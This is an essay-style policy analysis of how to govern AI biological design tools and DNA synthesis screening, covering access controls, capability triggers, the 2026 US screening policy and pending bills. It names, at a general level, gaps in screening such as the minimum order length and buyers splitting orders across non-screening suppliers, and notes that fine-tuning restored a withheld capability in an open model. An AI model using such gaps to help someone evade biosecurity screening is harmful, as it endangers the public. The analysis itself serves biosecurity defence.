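A few large companies make the leading chatbots, and each has lawyers, a security team and a published safety framework. But many biological tools come from universities and research institutes, where scientists expect to share their work. Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, told Axios that pharmaceutical companies already restrict many of their tools and data because these are proprietary. Guerra was more worried about open tools and data (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

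Developers who do restrict access come under pressure to stop. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. DeepMind first offered it only through a web server, so users could query the model but not run or adapt it themselves. Researchers objected, and DeepMind then released the code and made the weights available on request for noncommercial work. The researchers had a good scientific case, because a model that only its owner can run is hard to check or build on. But a server lets the owner watch for suspicious patterns of use and cut off a user's access.

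Safeguards built into an open model tend not to last. Evo 1 is a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left some virus data out of the training so that it would be bad at designing dangerous viruses, and they published its weights. Other researchers later trained it on the missing kind of data and recovered much of that ability.

Training also takes little computation by the standards of chatbots. The largest version of Evo 2, the successor model, has about 40 billion parameters and learned from roughly 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The 25,000 chips that needed 116 days to reach 10^26 operations would finish in under three days. The total is well below the thresholds in California and the EU. It is above the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's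 order set for models trained on biological sequences, but that order has since been revoked.

There is no agreed way to test these tools either. Testers can give a chatbot a virology exam, but a design tool produces sequences, and often the only way to learn whether a sequence works is to make it, which nobody should do if the intended function is dangerous. Testers can use other models to predict whether the design would work, but those predictions can be wrong, which is why OpenAI retired a test of that kind. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have produced a global index that ranks tools by risk. Such an assessment goes out of date quickly, so RAND is planning a platform for continuous monitoring, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

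A tool's risk can change while the tool stays the same. Many of these programs are awkward to use, which has probably kept some people from using them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that general-purpose AI agents can manage the first steps of using them, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They recommend targeted tests of whether agents can also do the design work. A finding that a tool is safe should therefore lapse when much better agents appear, though the tool's academic developers may have moved on to another project by then.

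Most biological software does not need this attention. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that materially help with design, engineering or experimental planning, and sets aside many that only classify or interpret data. A threshold that covered every program biologists use would waste evaluators' time and annoy the people whose cooperation they need.

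### Watching the data first

The RAND framework builds on an idea from *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the relevant recommendation, which asked the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) to track both the biological data that AI models could learn from and the capabilities that emerge. A good model needs good data, so a new dataset gives some warning of what models may soon be able to do.

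The recommendation is that evaluators look for a certain capability once someone collects a certain dataset, and watch for a certain kind of output once a model gains that capability. In one example, the dataset reliably links the genetic sequences of viruses to how they spread among people. Once such data exist, evaluators should look for models that predict how easily a virus spreads and that someone could use to design a new threat.

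Trigger-and-response plans delay restrictions until there is something specific to restrict. In 2025 the Academies judged that AI tools could design simple biological molecules but were far from creating new self-replicating pathogens, and that physically producing any design in a laboratory was still a major bottleneck. Restricting research because of what the tools might do later would have slowed work on vaccines for an uncertain gain. In August 2026 Guerra still thought that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

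The weakness is that the response in every example is another observation. Evaluators should "monitor", "watch" or "assess", but nobody has to act on what they find. An invented case shows where a finding fails to lead to action.

Suppose a public project releases a large dataset on how viruses spread. Government evaluators look for models trained on it, as the Academies recommend, and find Dunlin, built by a university group. They test it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, on a harmless property that stands in for the dangerous one. Dunlin's predictions are correct 78% of the time, above the 70% limit the evaluators had announced. Chance is less of a problem than in Tern's trial, because a computer test can include thousands of cases, but skill at the harmless property may not carry over to the dangerous one. The evaluators decide that it probably does and assess the risk as serious.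 Their work under the recommendation ends with that assessment, and the group can still publish Dunlin's weights immediately.

Someone also has to choose the response and make it binding before the test. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a suitable response from a January 2026 paper by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The paper sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes between using a tool through a server and holding the full model with its code, data and weights. Each combination of risk level and access type has its own checks on the user, their institution and their project. Dunlin's score could move it to a level where outsiders may use it only through a server, after those checks.

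The university group probably could not run such a service, since few academic developers have the money or staff to vet users and monitor their queries. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that the federal government host these tools centrally. The group's research grant could require it to submit Dunlin for testing before release and to accept the result. If the group ignored the condition, the funding agency could stop paying. A privately funded laboratory would not be bound by any of this unless Congress passed a law.

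### Panjabi's three triggers

In October 2026, Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, proposed a shorter list in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). He names three developments to watch for and an action to take in response to each. He observes that people warned that year of AI crossing dangerous lines, but nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand what to do when that happened.

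| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before deployment |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers build watermarking and tracing into biological design tools |
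| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines |

All three concern the step from a computer to a laboratory. That step is a better place to look than a chatbot's answers, because benchmark scores poorly predicted what novices in Boston could do. But as the five Anthropic cases that Panjabi cites show, disclosing that scientists used Claude does not by itself establish what Claude enabled them to do.

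The actions are less convincing as responses, because at least two of them would have to come before their triggers. A supplier can recognise a sequence as AI-generated only if the tool has already marked it, so watermarking has to start before anyone orders one. Independent testing before deployment is one of the main ways to discover that AI has replaced an expert's judgement, so it also has to come first. These are good reasons to start both now, but a response to the second trigger would be more like holding the order, telling the FBI and asking the tool's developer to suspend the user. Panjabi also gives no figures for "substantially reduced", so two officials could disagree about whether the third trigger had been met.

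### Where the comparison with pandemic alerts works

Panjabi uses a decision from 2023 as his model. The Situation Room reported that bird flu had infected a father in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If this was the start of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi advised waiting, because the team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the signal to act. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years, found nothing unusual, and held off on briefing the president.

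The comparison holds in the most important respect, which is that people who choose a trigger in advance are less likely to change it because they are frightened or have a product to launch. An agreed trigger also protects against overreaction, and having one might have helped Anthropic in June. Everyone in Panjabi's story also knew who would make the decision.

The comparison holds less well for the evidence. Health officials had years of emergency-room records as a baseline, and none exists for biological misuse of AI. Hospitals had no reason to hide patients, but someone planning an attack would hide their work, and a company may prefer not to look closely. Waiting made sense in 2023 because more data would arrive within days. Waiting for evidence about an AI tool helps only if someone is collecting it, and if the weights become public in the meantime, the government can no longer restrict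 access to them.

Pandemic alerts have also failed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recount that COVID-19 reached the United States during flu season, and that emergency-room surveillance could not distinguish the first wave from ordinary influenza. The surveillance relied on much the same comparison with previous years that had correctly reassured Panjabi's team. A well-chosen trigger can therefore fail to fire if the monitoring behind it is set up to detect something familiar. AI evaluators face the same danger when they test only for the capabilities they thought of last year.

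### What DNA screening requires in the United States

Turning a designed sequence into a physical organism usually requires DNA, which scientists order from companies or print in short pieces with a benchtop machine. A supplier can check the order and the customer without knowing whether the idea came from Claude, an open design tool or a textbook. Screening therefore works without a finding that any model has crossed a capability threshold, and it still works after someone steals or publishes a model's weights.

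On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to

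- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through screening software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use on terms that NIST checks. NIST also writes the standards, maintains the list and algorithm that define a sequence of concern, and tests the screeners itself by trying to get past them. Under the 2024 framework that this policy replaces, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The new requirements phase in over 340 days and will not apply in full until October 2027.

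### Enforcement through research money

The executive branch did this without a new statute by attaching conditions to federal research funding. A violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Five years of ineligibility would cost a university that receives $300 million a year in federal research funding $1.5 billion. By comparison, California's largest fine for a developer that breaks its safety framework is $1 million.

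The government might hesitate to impose so large a penalty for one careless order, which makes the threat less credible. But the policy also makes compliance material to federal payments for the purposes of the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Someone who knowingly claims federal money while breaking an important condition can owe several times what the government lost. The act also generally lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. A laboratory technician who saw a colleague buying from an uncertified supplier could therefore have a way to enforce the rule, whereas members of the public have no such way to enforce SB 53.

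The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals with no federal funding. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders but does not require it. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also rewrite the policy, and NIST must do its part only as far as its funding allows.

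When the policy appeared, three scientists raised other problems in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST had the money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace the many already in use, but they do not have to. Gronvall added that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but that the minimum length still left room for evasion, especially when no supplier can see what a customer buys elsewhere.

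Remote-controlled "cloud" laboratories are another gap. Customers design an experiment on a computer and machines carry it out, so customers could need much less of the hands-on skill that many participants in the Boston trial lacked. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no uniform or mandatory screening of these laboratories' customers or experiments, and federal biosafety requirements apply only to laboratories that receive federal money.

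### The bills in Congress

A statute could cover every supplier. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would move toward that. When Panjabi wrote in October, the Senate bill had not advanced since January. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for a combined version early in the next Congress. NTI wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment that cover all suppliers and machine makers, whoever their customers are.

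Unusually for an industry, major American DNA companies have endorsed a law regulating their whole domestic market, presumably because careful suppliers now lose business to those that skip screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the idea's momentum partly to this support and partly to both parties' interest in national security, but warns that Congress may deadlock and companies may capture the regulator. Hopkins also thinks American market-access rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, since foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

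Covering nearly every supplier matters because a buyer needs only one that doesn't screen. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set 2030 goals for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screen and nine in ten of those would catch a particular dangerous order, a supplier picked at random stops it 72% of the time. If a buyer tries three suppliers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one fills the order is about 63%, but the chance that at least one flags it is about 98%. Much of the protection therefore comes from suppliers reporting the orders they flag, and it fails if a buyer can tell in advance who doesn't screen. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues want disclosures to leave that uncertain. A public list of certified suppliers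 works against this aim unless it includes nearly every supplier.

### When AI designs the sequence

How well screening works depends partly on the type of model. Most screening has compared orders with lists of known pathogens and toxins, which suits the risk of a chatbot helping a novice make a known weapon. A design tool could produce a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want screeners to predict what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, and they cite a federal research programme developing such predictions. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

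Predicting what a sequence does requires the same kinds of models and data that raise biosecurity concerns. If the government restricted data on dangerous sequences too tightly, companies that write screening software would struggle to recognise those sequences. A reasonable compromise, proposed in *Science* in February 2026, would restrict only a small set of new, high-risk data, in five tiers modelled on laboratory safety levels. In the top tier, approved researchers could analyse the data in a secure environment but not download them. Screening companies would be natural candidates for approval.

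### Controls on models or on materials

CSET argues for measures that work against biological threats from any source, since pathogens and toxins could cause great harm long before AI. The earlier invented example with six stages illustrates the possible effect of such a measure. The attacker had a 1.6% chance of completing every stage without AI and a 5.1% chance with an AI model. If one stage is ordering DNA, and screening now stops 72% of attempts at it, the chance with the model falls to 1.4%, slightly less than the attacker had before AI. If the attacker can try three suppliers, it falls only to 3.2%, though by then someone has almost certainly filed a report.

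DNA screening does not change the factor by which a model raises the chance of success, so a developer whose threshold is a ratio would have to act with or without national screening. A developer that looks at absolute harm could cite good screening as a reason to do less. That would be fair if the screening were as good as assumed, but dangerous if it covered only laboratories with federal grants.

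The two kinds of control also burden researchers differently. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and the software flags 1% of the honest ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 honest orders. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be $1 million, or a dollar per order. Most scientists would never notice that, but the FBI would receive about 27 false alarms a day if screeners sent it every one. Esvelt also expects a heavy load for universities' biosafety officers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest tax refunds or subsidies for suppliers, since screening takes up more of their budgets as DNA gets cheaper.

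Restricting a design tool burdens researchers more than screening DNA orders does, and the burden is harder to see. A student at a small university may fail an institutional check or not bother to apply, and nobody records the experiments they would have done. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, treats the conflict between access controls and open science as a central difficulty. So it seems right to screen all DNA orders without waiting for a trigger, and to restrict only the few tools that cross a threshold. Some biological threats don't require ordered DNA, though, and preventing those would depend more on controls on models.

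Screening could have its own triggers. If NIST found that sequences from a new design tool were getting past the screeners, a rule agreed in advance could give NIST 14 days to update the screening algorithm, give screeners another 14 to install the update, and require suppliers to hold doubtful orders in the meantime. Most of what this rule would need already exists for federally funded buyers, because NIST tests the screeners and decides what counts as a sequence of concern, and a supplier needs a verified screener to keep its certification. There are still no deadlines, and no guaranteed budget for the people who would have to meet them.
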